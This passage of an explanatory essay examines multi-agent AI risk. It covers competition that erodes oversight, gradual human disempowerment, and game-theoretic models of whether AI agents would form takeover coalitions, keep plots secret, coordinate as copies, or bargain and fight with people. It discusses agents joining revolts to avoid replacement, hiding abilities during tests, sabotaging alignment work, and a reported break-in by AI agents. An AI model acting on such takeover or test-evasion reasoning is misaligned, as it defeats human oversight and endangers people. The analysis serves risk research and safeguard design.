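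The models are also of little use for understanding accidents, because nearly all of them assume that the owner knows every action open to the agent. People who worry about AI accidents fear an action that nobody thought of. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the owner was less rational than the agent. They also found that small changes in a model's assumptions could completely change its results. After a reader pointed out that agents earn no rent at all in some models, they corrected their essay. They concluded that existing research provides little evidence about AI risk in either direction, but that new models could estimate how much AI agents might gain. Those gains might be extra computing time instead of wages.

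Hanson replied that people can always dismiss economic theory by saying that its assumptions don't quite fit. He added that owners are often unaware of what their human agents can do, so if this mattered as much as Carlier and Davidson suggested, someone should be able to build a useful model of it. This is a fair challenge, but a model that leaves out unexpected actions can't show that they are harmless.

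The disagreement depends heavily on enforcement. Most of the models assume that courts will uphold contracts. Stuart Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, points out that human agents betray the people they work for when they can get away with it, so Hanson's case relies on institutions that can catch and punish powerful AI agents. Carlier and Davidson think this is realistic while AI agents are about as clever as people, or if other powerful AI systems help enforce the rules. They also argue that people would stop using agents they couldn't hold to a contract. That seems too optimistic if some agents behave well only until it is safe to stop, as Carlsmith feared.

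Two historical cases test Hanson's example. Edward V became king of England at twelve, in 1483. His uncle Richard, who was supposed to protect him, took the throne within three months, and Edward was not seen in public after that summer. In France, Cardinal Mazarin governed for the young Louis XIV and became enormously rich, but Louis took over a stronger kingdom than the one he had inherited. Both ministers were able, but Richard could make himself king, while Mazarin, an Italian-born cardinal, could not. Mazarin's fortune was an agency rent that France could afford. How much an AI agent could safely know or earn may likewise depend on whether it could ever do without its owner.

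Carlier and Davidson note that AI systems are easy to copy, which should increase competition among agents and reduce the rents that any one of them can demand. But Hanson lists easy coordination among agents as one thing that makes them harder to manage, and copies of an AI system may coordinate more easily than ministers do.

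## Harm from competition that no one intends

Even if AI agents do exactly what their owners want, so that there is no principal-agent problem, competition can leave all the owners worse off than if none had sought an advantage over the others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes harms that no single actor intended as systemic risks, separate from misuse and misalignment. Some researchers think such competition could end in extinction or a permanent loss of control, even if no agent wanted power.

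### Ten firms

Suppose ten firms use AI agents, and employees check what the agents decide. Any firm can save 5 by dropping its checks, but its unchecked agents then cause accidents that cost every firm 1, including itself. A firm that does this alone gains 5 − 1 = 4. If all ten do it, each saves 5 and loses 10, so each ends up 5 worse off.

A firm can't avoid this by being sensible on its own. If *k* other firms have dropped their checks, a firm that keeps them ends up with −*k*, while one that drops them gets 5 − (*k* + 1), or 4 − *k*. Dropping them is better by 4 whatever the others do, and cleverer managers would reach the same conclusion sooner.

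The firms can do better by agreement. A fine of more than 4 would make dropping the checks unprofitable. Even an agreement among six firms could leave each of them with −4 instead of −5, although the other four would free-ride and end up with 1. Repeated dealings also help. If every firm keeps its checks only as long as all the others do, a firm that drops them gains 4 once and then loses 5 in every later round. That threat works only if the others notice the breach and the first breach does no lasting damage.

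The example is too hopeful in assuming that the firms bear all the harm themselves. If 70% of it falls on the public instead, each firm that drops its checks costs every firm only 0.3, and when all ten do it, each comes out 5 − 3 = 2 ahead. The firms then no longer have a collective action problem, because they all profit from dropping their checks, and somebody outside would have to stop them.

### The production web

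Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story in which competition between companies ends in human extinction. It begins with software that can do nearly all of a business manager's work. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies make deals faster, so they increasingly trade with one another. Eventually automated companies in materials, property, construction and power, together with robotic factories, can supply all of one another's needs. Critch calls this network the production web. Within a few years most of its companies have replaced their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

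At first people do well, because goods are plentiful and cheap. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without the payment records they need for an audit. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Courts find no harm, because they judge companies by how well consumers are doing. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives threaten human survival, the factories are well defended and supply too many basic needs for anyone to shut them down. The companies no longer have to please people, and they gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

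Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But some countries attract the companies with looser rules and grow rich, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence.

Critch says the versions all involve a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who leads. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one person. Critch argues that fixing one AI system or closing one company would similarly not stop the production web, because a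 competitor would take over the work. He wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as improve the agents.

Critch's second example is war. Two countries deter each other with systems that detect an attack and trigger total retaliation. In one version the machines retaliate by themselves, in the other people have orders to do it, and in both a malfunction kills everyone. Petrov's refusal to trust a false alarm in 1983 is a reason to doubt that the two versions are equally dangerous. Every version of Critch's stories ends badly, but that is weak evidence because he chose the endings. The stories show that many different routes could lead to the same outcome, but not that any of them is likely.

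### Would loyal agents let this happen?

Paul Christiano, who had described a future of AI systems chasing measurable targets, objected in the comments on Critch's post. He agreed that a company run by an aligned AI would automate and invest as much as it could, but said it would do so for its shareholders and spend the proceeds as they wished. In his view, Critch had not explained why shareholders stopped getting what they wanted. If oxygen ran short, an aligned company would work hard to secure it, because its owners need to breathe, and an aligned chief executive would tell the board what was happening. Christiano concluded that the companies in Critch's story were misaligned in the ordinary sense, and that the best remedy was to align them.

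Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. He imagined an automated chief executive that at first meets regularly with the board so that it can be corrected. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them. It warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board goes ahead because other companies have already dropped their meetings. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this. Critch added that small shortfalls in alignment matter when a system makes many decisions, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That calculation assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way, which is roughly what happens once the meetings stop.

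Christiano was not persuaded. He considered a system that keeps the board happy while drifting away from what the board wants to be a central example of misalignment. He also thought that looking after people would cost too little to decide who wins. Suppose most owners reinvest 99% of their income, while one group reinvests 95% and lives on the rest. Christiano guessed that the group's share of the world's wealth would halve by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, the group would lose only about a third of its share. Critch accepted that the long-run cost is tiny, but he worried about the early years, when a slightly less scrupulous company or country could pull ahead in steps too small for anyone to treat as an emergency.

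Carl Shulman pointed out that a handful of governments control most of the world's economy and weapons. He argued that they have regulated companies and invaded countries over far smaller threats than extinction, and that honest AI advisers would warn their leaders that they were about to die with everyone else. He thought reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk, but conceded that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous gambles. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that rival cultures would relax their control over technology until it caused extinction this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single system.

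Christiano and Shulman have the stronger case about extinction. Running out of oxygen is slow, easy to foresee and fatal to the shareholders, so loyal agents probably wouldn't allow it. Critch's case is better for harms that owners can tolerate or that fall on other people. The ten firms could all have perfectly loyal agents and still each lose 5. The agents would warn their owners, which would make an agreement easier to reach, but the owners might still fail to reach one.

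### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions have served people so far partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions could not run without people. Employers need workers, who can strike or leave, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and a public that mostly consents to obey. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, institutions lose this second reason to look after people, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the deliberate controls to weaken too.

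In the economy, the first effect would be on wages. If people earned a smaller share of income, they would also account for a smaller share of spending, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may stay comfortable but have less and less say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet their basic needs. Relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment if, for example, automated businesses could pay far more than people for land and electricity.

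Culture has always depended on people to make it and pass it on, so ideas that ruined the people who held them tended to spread less well. If AI systems wrote most articles, songs and arguments, and kept people company, this check would weaken. *Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture first in the sequence because culture shapes the values people use to govern everything else. The paper cites social media algorithms as proof that this has already begun, but studies disagree about how much those algorithms have changed people's politics.

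A state that taxes AI companies and uses machines as police would depend less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare it with states that live on income from natural resources and so have less need to bargain with taxpayers. Norway is an exception, since it has enormous oil revenues and is one of the world's most democratic countries. But it was a democracy before it found oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive such a change if they are in place early. Democracies also spend a great deal on pensioners, even though pensioners do little paid work, partly because pensioners vote and partly because workers expect to grow old.

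Kulveit and colleagues think the three areas would make one another worse. Voters might ask the state to tax AI companies and share out the money. The companies could spend some of their profits lobbying against the tax and persuading the public that it is backward. If they won, they would have even more to spend. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told 80,000 Hours in an interview that people whose only income came from the state might become full-time activists, because they could only get ahead by persuading the government to pay their group more. He said others might come to see keeping people alive as a waste, when the same resources could support millions of virtual beings that seemed more deserving.

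The connections could also work in people's favour. Tom Davidson, who had studied the principal-agent literature with Carlier, asked why an economy, culture and state that start out serving people wouldn't help keep one another that way. Rich voters can defend their rights, and a state that answers to voters can protect their incomes. The paper's answer is that automation puts pressure on all three at once. Nobody has the numbers to tell whether that pressure is strong enough to turn the connections against people.

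### What would make the loss permanent?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way of getting it back. Dependence alone is not enough, because people already depend on things they could not replace, such as the electricity grid, without having lost control of their future.

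The second condition is harder to meet, because people have regained lost power many times, usually by refusing to work, pay or fight, or by using force. Strikes and mutinies would no longer work if machines had replaced the workers and soldiers. People could also forget how to do what the machines do. Switching the machines off would then cause a famine, so no government would dare to do it. People might still have the vote, but *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which elections continue for decades while representatives approve recommendations that nobody understands.

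This loss of skills and power need not be permanent. A later generation might relearn the skills or persuade the AI systems to hand power back. A permanent loss is more plausible if the systems resist, and the danger then starts to resemble an ordinary takeover.

### The critics

The economist Tyler Cowen called the paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen but was far from convinced. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), he asks when humans were ever in control. He also points out that anyone would be helpless if the rest of society combined against him, but this rarely happens because people don't collude that well. He sees no reason to think AI systems in China and America would collude against humans either, and he expects checks and balances to last.

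The point about collusion works better against arguments that assume a deliberate coalition than against this one, in which rivalry leads the ten firms to harm one another without colluding. Cowen's first question is harder for Kulveit and colleagues to answer, because nobody planned the industrial revolution or can direct the world economy today. Still, people could lose much of the influence they do have.

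Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that human wages could vanish but says that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to their human owners, and if they earn wages, governments can tax them. He agrees that most people could lose power this way, because most own little, but he doubts that everyone would. The leaders of a few countries and companies would have truthful AI advisers, a strong wish to keep their positions, and few others to bargain with. Davidson guesses that a world in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

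Davidson also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because he expects companies to set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. If those systems were honest enough to help, the problem would shrink. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would be AI takeover. He calls his notes rough, and he tried to make the best case for the other side. In that argument, people prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down the risks, and companies compete to supply them. People who want the truth hold out for a while, but they use less AI and become a shrinking minority.

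Kulveit replied in the comments that someone can hold power formally without actually having it. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King doesn't decide what it collects or how the government spends the money. Another reader objected that kings rarely gave up power quietly. Parliament's supporters fought Charles I and executed him in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688, so the history looks more like a takeover. Both arguments are partly right. After 1688, British monarchs lost most of their remaining powers without a war, and none has vetoed an act of Parliament since 1708.

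Replies defending the paper also stressed that living on capital alone is precarious. Someone who loses her savings can get by if she can still earn a wage, but someone who lives only on savings depends on the state to protect those savings. This is a reason to think that power could narrow to very few people, which Davidson already accepts. If a few dozen people permanently ruled everyone else, some humans would still control their future but most would not, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks for anyone outside that group.

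Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse, and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In reality, people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, which makes a smooth decline less likely. But Jedlička thinks the most serious disruption may come from conflict over AI that people expect, before it arrives.

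### Measuring the process

Researchers have started to test parts of the argument. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, or lead the user to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions. Some users asked Claude what to write in romantic messages, word for word, and when to send them, and a few later regretted it. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

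Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the data came from conversations that users chose to rate, and the kind of user who gives ratings may have changed. Users also rated these conversations more favourably than average, which is slight evidence for Davidson's account, in which companies weaken people's judgement by giving them what they like. However, Sharma and colleagues studied individuals, and relying on Claude for personal tasks such as writing love letters does not mean that a person has lost political or economic power.

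The economic evidence is mostly about the near future. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths for the American economy up to 2030. On the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment, which would disempower almost no one. Of the other two, one assumes substantial change and the other extreme change. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that forecasts differ sharply on whether AI will fully replace workers. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on nearly full replacement, because people whose work is still essential can withhold it.

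*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, advises governments and companies to track how many of the parties whose agreement settles a decision are human. It also advises them to test whether people could take back control of those decisions. The second measure seems more useful, because a hospital might let AI schedule every operation and still be safe if its staff practise scheduling by hand twice a year.

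Expert opinion adds little so far. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to assess a range of dangers. One put the chance of a catastrophic loss of human agency at 10% if current practice continues and 5% with cheap, practical safeguards. Another suspected that people would lose track of millions of interacting agents. The paper records these as individual comments, so they don't show what the group believes.

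### Can people cooperate in time?

AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* gives two reasons for doubt. The first is that no known collective action problem has ever threatened humanity's existence. AI might make such problems worse, for instance by helping companies find pesticides whose harms are harder to trace, but they would have to get much worse to become existential.

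This is a fair point about the size of the claim, though the nuclear arms race came closer than most. The past may also be a poor guide because every harmful competition so far has needed people to carry it on, so it could not continue without them. When a fishing fleet destroys its fishery, for example, the fishermen go out of business and the fishing stops. A production web that ran without people, which does not yet exist, would not have this limit.

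The second reason is that AI could help people cooperate. Rivals race hardest when they are unsure who is ahead, and AI could give them better information. It could also draft treaties and check that everyone keeps to them. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a speaker who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* was unsure whether these problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. For example, AI diplomats might end an arms race between neighbouring states, but they might also compete to make threats they could not take back.

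Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how people manage commons, which are shared resources, such as pastures and fisheries, that overuse can ruin. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes villages that had managed theirs for centuries without the government control or private ownership that some economists had assumed was necessary. In Törbel, Switzerland, a rule from 1517 let each villager send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter. The official who fined offenders kept half of the money. At Alanya, in Turkey, fishermen drew lots for fishing spots and moved to the next spot each day. If someone took the wrong spot, the man whose turn it was would notice.

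The successful groups had clear limits on who could use the resource, helped to make their own rules, watched one another and punished first offences lightly. Ostrom found failures too, including other Turkish fisheries where more and more boats arrived. Her cases involved at most about 15,000 people, who mostly lived near one another and could see what their neighbours did. The leading AI companies are few enough to bargain with one another, but they can't easily check what the others are doing, and anyone who downloads a capable model can become another competitor.

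The Montreal Protocol shows that states can do something similar on a global scale. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut CFC production. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the treaty. Countries have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

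The treaty changed each country's incentives. It restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, which worked like a fine on free-riders, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch. The few companies that made most of the CFCs could develop and sell substitutes instead. Substitutes reduce the gain from cheating. In the example of the ten firms, if checking agents cost so little that dropping the checks saved less than 1, no firm would want to drop them even without a fine. Research that makes oversight cheaper could therefore have some of the same effect as a treaty.

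Cheating on the Montreal Protocol is also easy to detect from a distance. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Air samples helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China, the authorities there acted, and emissions fell. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its electricity use, but they cannot tell from any outside measurement whether people there still check what the AI agents do.

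## Whether many agents would combine against people or check one another

Agents trying to take power would have to form a coalition unless one of them could do it alone. People find this hard because members doubt that the others will take part, hope to benefit without taking risks, and sometimes go to the police. AI agents might have the same difficulties, though copies of one model might not. The outcome also depends on whether other agents would oppose the coalition and whether people could offer agents something better than joining it.

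### Free-riding

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a common interest often fail to act on it. If a union wins higher wages for a whole factory, workers who never joined get them too, so each worker is better off letting the others pay the dues and go on strike. The problem is worse in large groups, where one member's contribution makes little difference and nobody notices who hasn't contributed. Olson concluded that large groups rarely act on a common interest without compulsion or rewards that only members receive. American doctors, for example, joined their medical association partly for its journals and its help with malpractice suits.

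Suppose 1,000 agents would each gain 100 units of value if people lost control. An agent that helps bring this about loses 1 unit and raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. Its expected gain from helping is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 units, less than the 1 unit it loses, so it doesn't help. If every agent reasons this way, none helps and people keep control, although each agent would have come out 99 units ahead if all had helped.

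This result depends on what the agents want. If each wants computing time for itself, even exact copies would leave the work to one another. But an agent that cared equally about all 1,000 would value its help at 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, and would willingly give up 1 to provide it. Agents that all want the same outcome and don't mind which of them brings it about would also help. A shared disposition therefore removes free-riding only if it includes a shared goal.

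### When joining pays

Suppose each agent that joins a takeover attempt gains *b* if the attempt succeeds and loses *c* if it fails, while an agent that stays out gets nothing. If the chance of success is *p*, the expected value of joining is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). With *b* = 4 and *c* = 16, an agent should join only if the chance of success is above 80%.

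The threshold depends on what each agent stands to gain or lose. If agents that stayed out would still get half the benefit, free-riding becomes attractive and the threshold rises to 16/18, or 89%. If the winners would take 12 from every agent that stayed out, it falls to 16/32, or 50%. An agent that expects its developer to replace it next week might lose only 1 if the attempt failed, so it should join at any chance of success above 20%.

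The chance of success usually depends on how many others join, which is why expectations matter so much in coups. Suppose the chance of success equals the share of agents that take part, and each agent joins only if the chance is at least 80%. If they all expect 79% of the others to join, nobody does. Something that convinced them that 81% were ready could bring them all in at once, in a sudden revolt of the kind Karnofsky described.

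People can use the same rule to discourage agents from joining a revolt. Developers already stage temptations to see how their models react. If an agent thought that one in four invitations to revolt was such a test, its chance of success could not exceed 75%, and under the rule it should refuse them all. This works only while agents can't tell the tests from real invitations.

### Informers

A coalition also has to keep its plans secret. If each member has an independent 1% chance of reporting the plot, a plot of ten has a 90% chance of staying secret, a plot of 100 has a 37% chance, and a plot of 500 has less than a 1% chance. Human plotters can reduce this risk by telling very few people, as Asahara did, but that would not work for a takeover that needed most of the world's agents.

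A plot would be much harder to keep secret if agents were slightly more likely to report it. If each agent's chance of reporting rose from 1% to 5%, a plot involving 100 agents would stay secret less than 1% of the time. Developers could train agents to report plots and give them an easy way to do it.

This assumes that one report is enough, but someone also has to read it, believe it and be able to act on it. If a million agents each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm each year, people would receive about three false reports a day. A company could investigate that many, but it might stop taking them seriously after a few months.

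### What copies change

An agent has to guess what strangers will do, but it can judge what its copies will do from its own inclinations, because copies with the same information will probably lean the same way. Suppose each copy would join a revolt that had at least an 80% chance of success, and a revolt by all of them would succeed 90% of the time. They might all join without communicating. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence of what one's copies will choose, but copies may act alike whichever side is right.

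Copies could also keep secrets better, because secrecy depends more on the number of different dispositions than on the number of agents. If 500 copies always made the same decision about reporting a plot, it would stay secret with a probability of 99%, the same as a plot of one. If the 500 were instead 50 copies each of ten models that decided independently of one another, the probability would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

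Real copies of a model are less uniform than this. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Copies also read different documents as they work. In July 2026, only some of the OpenAI agents that were in contact with one another joined the break-in at Hugging Face.

A 1% chance of reporting could therefore mean two things. Each copy might independently report 1% of the time, in which case large plots would leak. Or there might be a 1% chance that the model is the kind that reports, in which case either every copy would report or none would. Developers can partly tell these apart by putting a model in the same staged plot 1,000 times. About ten reports would suggest the first, while no reports would suggest that every copy is unlikely to report.

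### Using rivals as a safeguard

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could use very capable AI systems without trusting any single one. They could put a question to systems with different training and knowledge, have others check the answers for mistakes, and limit what the systems remember or tell one another. To deceive people, the systems would have to settle on the same lie without planning it, and one honest system could expose the rest. On this view, designers can make collusion difficult even among highly intelligent systems.

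In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose building such limits into the agents themselves. They would replace one model that can do everything with several that each do one part of a task, such as planning or writing code, while others monitor and check the work. Each agent would be limited in what it can see, which tools it can use and whom it can contact. For example, an agent that can read private data should not be able to both visit untrusted websites and message outsiders, because a malicious website could trick it into leaking the data. The agent that hands out the work needs limits too, or it becomes the kind of single powerful system the design is meant to avoid.

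Hyland and colleagues take as their models firms, scientific communities, markets and regulators, which achieve things that no member could alone. They accept that their approach would produce less general ability from the same amount of computing. They also say that designers still have to solve problems including collusion and regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving those it regulates.

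The proposal is a research programme, and the evidence on dividing up work is mixed. An agent that sees only a fragment of a task can't plot much, but it may also fail to notice that the whole task is harmful, as happened in Shen and colleagues' experiment. Rival models may also be more alike than they look, because companies train them on much of the same text and some train on the output of other companies' models. A buyer who wants an independent check would have to test whether two models make the same mistakes, because buying from different companies doesn't guarantee independence.

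### Deals and fights between rivals

Agents that oppose one another might still fail to protect people. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria each took part of Poland, partly to avoid a war among themselves, and by 1795 they had taken the rest. Rival groups of AI agents could similarly divide the world's computers and power stations among themselves and leave none for people.

Such a deal would need some trust between the groups, because once people were out of the way, the stronger group could turn on the weaker one and no court would stop it. A weaker group that foresaw this might do better to warn people and take their side. People would be unwise to count on such an ally, though, since Poland did not find one in time.

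Some writers on AI risk assume that agents will have unlimited goals, and so expect them to fight rather than make deals. An agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips can't share it with one that wants to fill it with pencils, or even with its own next version if that version prefers a different colour of paperclip. Every new release therefore threatens every existing agent, which makes waiting dangerous.

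Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of defeating people today and no rivals. If rivals appear later, it would have to beat them too, with every contender equally likely to win. If its chance of defeating people doubles each year while the number of contenders, including itself, grows by half, its overall chance rises to about 2.4% after three years, so it should wait. If instead the number of contenders doubles each year while its chance of defeating people grows by half, its overall chance falls to about 0.4% after three years, so it should attack at once, even though it will almost certainly fail.

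If this is right, the weakest agents would attack first, giving people a series of warnings. Agents would also have reasons to report one another's plots and to join forces against whichever came closest to winning. This is reassuring only if failed attacks do little damage, and an attack can kill a great many people and still fail. Agents fighting over power stations could also cut off the electricity that hospitals and water pumps need, without intending to harm people.

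The argument also assumes that the agents' goals have no limits. Agents with more modest goals could divide resources among themselves, so they would be less likely to fight each other and more likely to make a deal at people's expense.

The ecosystems, markets and alliances that people can observe today are the ones that survived, so their apparent balance is weak evidence that competing AI agents would keep one another in check. A balance can also leave out some of those who were there before. Guam still has an ecosystem, but a snake that reached the island after the Second World War wiped out most of its native forest birds. Competing AI agents could likewise settle into a stable balance that doesn't include people.

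### Why a bargain can fail

People and agents could also try to reach a settlement. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states ever fail to settle, given that war destroys things both sides want. Suppose people and agents disagree over a prize worth 1. People would have a 0.7 chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 0.05 from the fighting itself. The expected value of war is then 0.65 for people and 0.25 for the agents. Any division that gives people between 0.65 and 0.75 is better for both sides than fighting. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides couldn't agree on such a division, which one side's expectation of winning doesn't explain by itself.

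One of Fearon's explanations for war is that each side knows things about its own strength that it has reason to hide. Before their war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately. The Japanese could not correct the Russians without revealing Japan's plans, and the Russians would not have believed a boast. Agents that hid their abilities during tests would create the same problem. People have an advantage that the Russians lacked, because they can examine a model before it is in a position to fight.

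The other explanation is a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer some deal to war, but one of them would later have a reason to break it, and nobody could enforce it. This can happen when one side is becoming stronger. Some German leaders were willing to risk war in 1914 partly because they feared the growth of Russian military power. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power explain several kinds of war that Fearon had described separately. AI agents could plausibly gain power faster than any state has.

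### An example with two periods

Suppose now that there is a prize of 1 today and another tomorrow, and whoever wins a war today gets both. People would have a 0.7 chance of winning today but only a 0.05 chance tomorrow, because the agents are improving. Each side loses 0.05 per period from war. For people, fighting could mean shutting down the agents while they resist.

Fighting today is worth 2 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.05 = 1.3 to people. If they keep the peace, the most they can get today is the whole prize, or 1. Tomorrow the agents could expect 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 from fighting, so they would give up at most 0.1. The best possible peace is therefore worth 1.1 to people, which is less than fighting today. In Fearon's own model, the stronger side leaves the weaker one only what it could get by fighting, which here is 0.05 − 0.05 = 0, so peace would be worth just 1.0.

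The war is still a waste. Fighting is worth 2 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the agents. If they could bind themselves to give people everything today and 0.4 tomorrow, people would get 1.4 and the agents 0.6, and both would be better off than if they fought. But the agents can't be trusted to hand over 0.4 tomorrow when they could fight and expect to keep 0.9. Fearon stresses that the declining side fights because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept once the other side is stronger, even if it doesn't fear a future attack.

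People could avoid this by slowing the shift in power. If people's chance of winning tomorrow were 0.25 instead of 0.05, the agents would concede up to 0.3, and the best peace would be worth as much as war. Fearon points out that the rising side may also have a reason to give up some of its new strength to avoid an attack. The agents could, for example, accept limits on how many copies can run.

Dependence on the agents would also prevent the war, but in a worse way. If hospitals and banks relied on the agents so heavily that people lost 0.3 a period by fighting, war today would be worth only 0.8 to them. People would choose peace today, but tomorrow they would have a 5% chance of winning any dispute.

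The example treats people as one party, which overstates how well they can coordinate. A company that shut down its best agents would lose customers to its competitors, while most of the benefit would go to everyone else. People might therefore fail to act even when acting was in their common interest, so Olson's collective action problem can protect the agents as well as the people they threaten.

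### Would trade keep the peace?

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving capable AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, to make peace worth more. Companies already have these rights. The case rests on safety, whether or not AI systems have feelings.

Under present law, AI systems are property, and their owners can delete or retrain them at will. A system whose goals differ from its owner's therefore has a reason to resist, and the owner has a reason to act first. Threatening the system with punishment adds little, because it already expects the worst. Salib and Goldstein represent this with invented payoffs:

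| | People leave agents alone | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents leave people alone** | 3,000 each | agents 0, people 5,000 |
| **Agents attack** | agents 5,000, people 0 | 1,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although they could have had 3,000.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be deleted would solve this. Such a right takes from people roughly what it gives to the agents, so the agents would expect people to withdraw it one day. A contract not to fight would be no better, since after a breach there might be no court left, or nobody to sue. Ordinary trade is more promising because each deal is small enough for a court to enforce. For example, an agent could design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each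 side, slightly more than a surprise attack would be worth.

There is some evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany were among each other's most important trading partners when they went to war in 1914. The evidence also comes from people who need one another, and AI agents may not need people for long.

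#### Patience and trust

The figure of 1,667 trades is based on valuing a trade in the distant future as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would in general only increase the number of trades required, but it could also mean that no number is enough. If each trade were worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, and attacking would always gain the agent more. With billions of trades a year, the loss of value from one to the next could be tiny, so the proposal could still work. But the prospect of future trade would do little to deter an attack by an agent that expected its developer to replace it within months.

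Even when trade is worth more than a surprise attack, each side has to trust the other, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack too, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. Trade that is barely better than a surprise attack would therefore be a very fragile protection. Suppose each side chooses once and for all whether to attack. Under Salib and Goldstein's payoffs, if a lasting peace is worth 5,001 to each side, an agent should keep the peace only if it is at least 99.9% sure that people will too. If peace is worth 6,000, the agent needs to be 50% sure, and if peace is worth 10,000, only 17%.

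Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but both prefer peace to a gunfight. He argues that repeated dealings can't help them, because a dead man can't retaliate in the next round. In the example of the ten firms, by contrast, a firm that cheated had to face the others again. Trade can therefore protect people only if they are worth more to the agents alive than their property would be worth without them.

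#### Does trade solve the commitment problem?

Salib and Goldstein accept that a party in decline may attack early, but they think trade avoids this problem because it benefits both sides. The two-period example suggests that this depends on how large the benefits are and who gets them. Suppose trade in peacetime adds *g* to each side in each period. If the agents kept only what they could get by fighting tomorrow, peace would be worth 1.1 + 3*g* to people, and a *g* of about 0.07 would be enough to prevent war. If the agents instead used their strength to take everything tomorrow, including people's gains from trade, peace would be worth only 1 + *g* to people, and *g* would have to be 0.3.

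Whether people keep their promises to the agents also matters, because a legislature could repeal the agents' rights or tax away everything they earned. Salib and Goldstein reply that governments seldom do this to foreign companies, because they would lose the trade. But their footnotes contain a counterexample. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants with Jewish ancestry, and foreigners became reluctant to do business in Portugal. The government could do little to stop the seizures, even though they were bad for the country.

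#### Would agents still need people?

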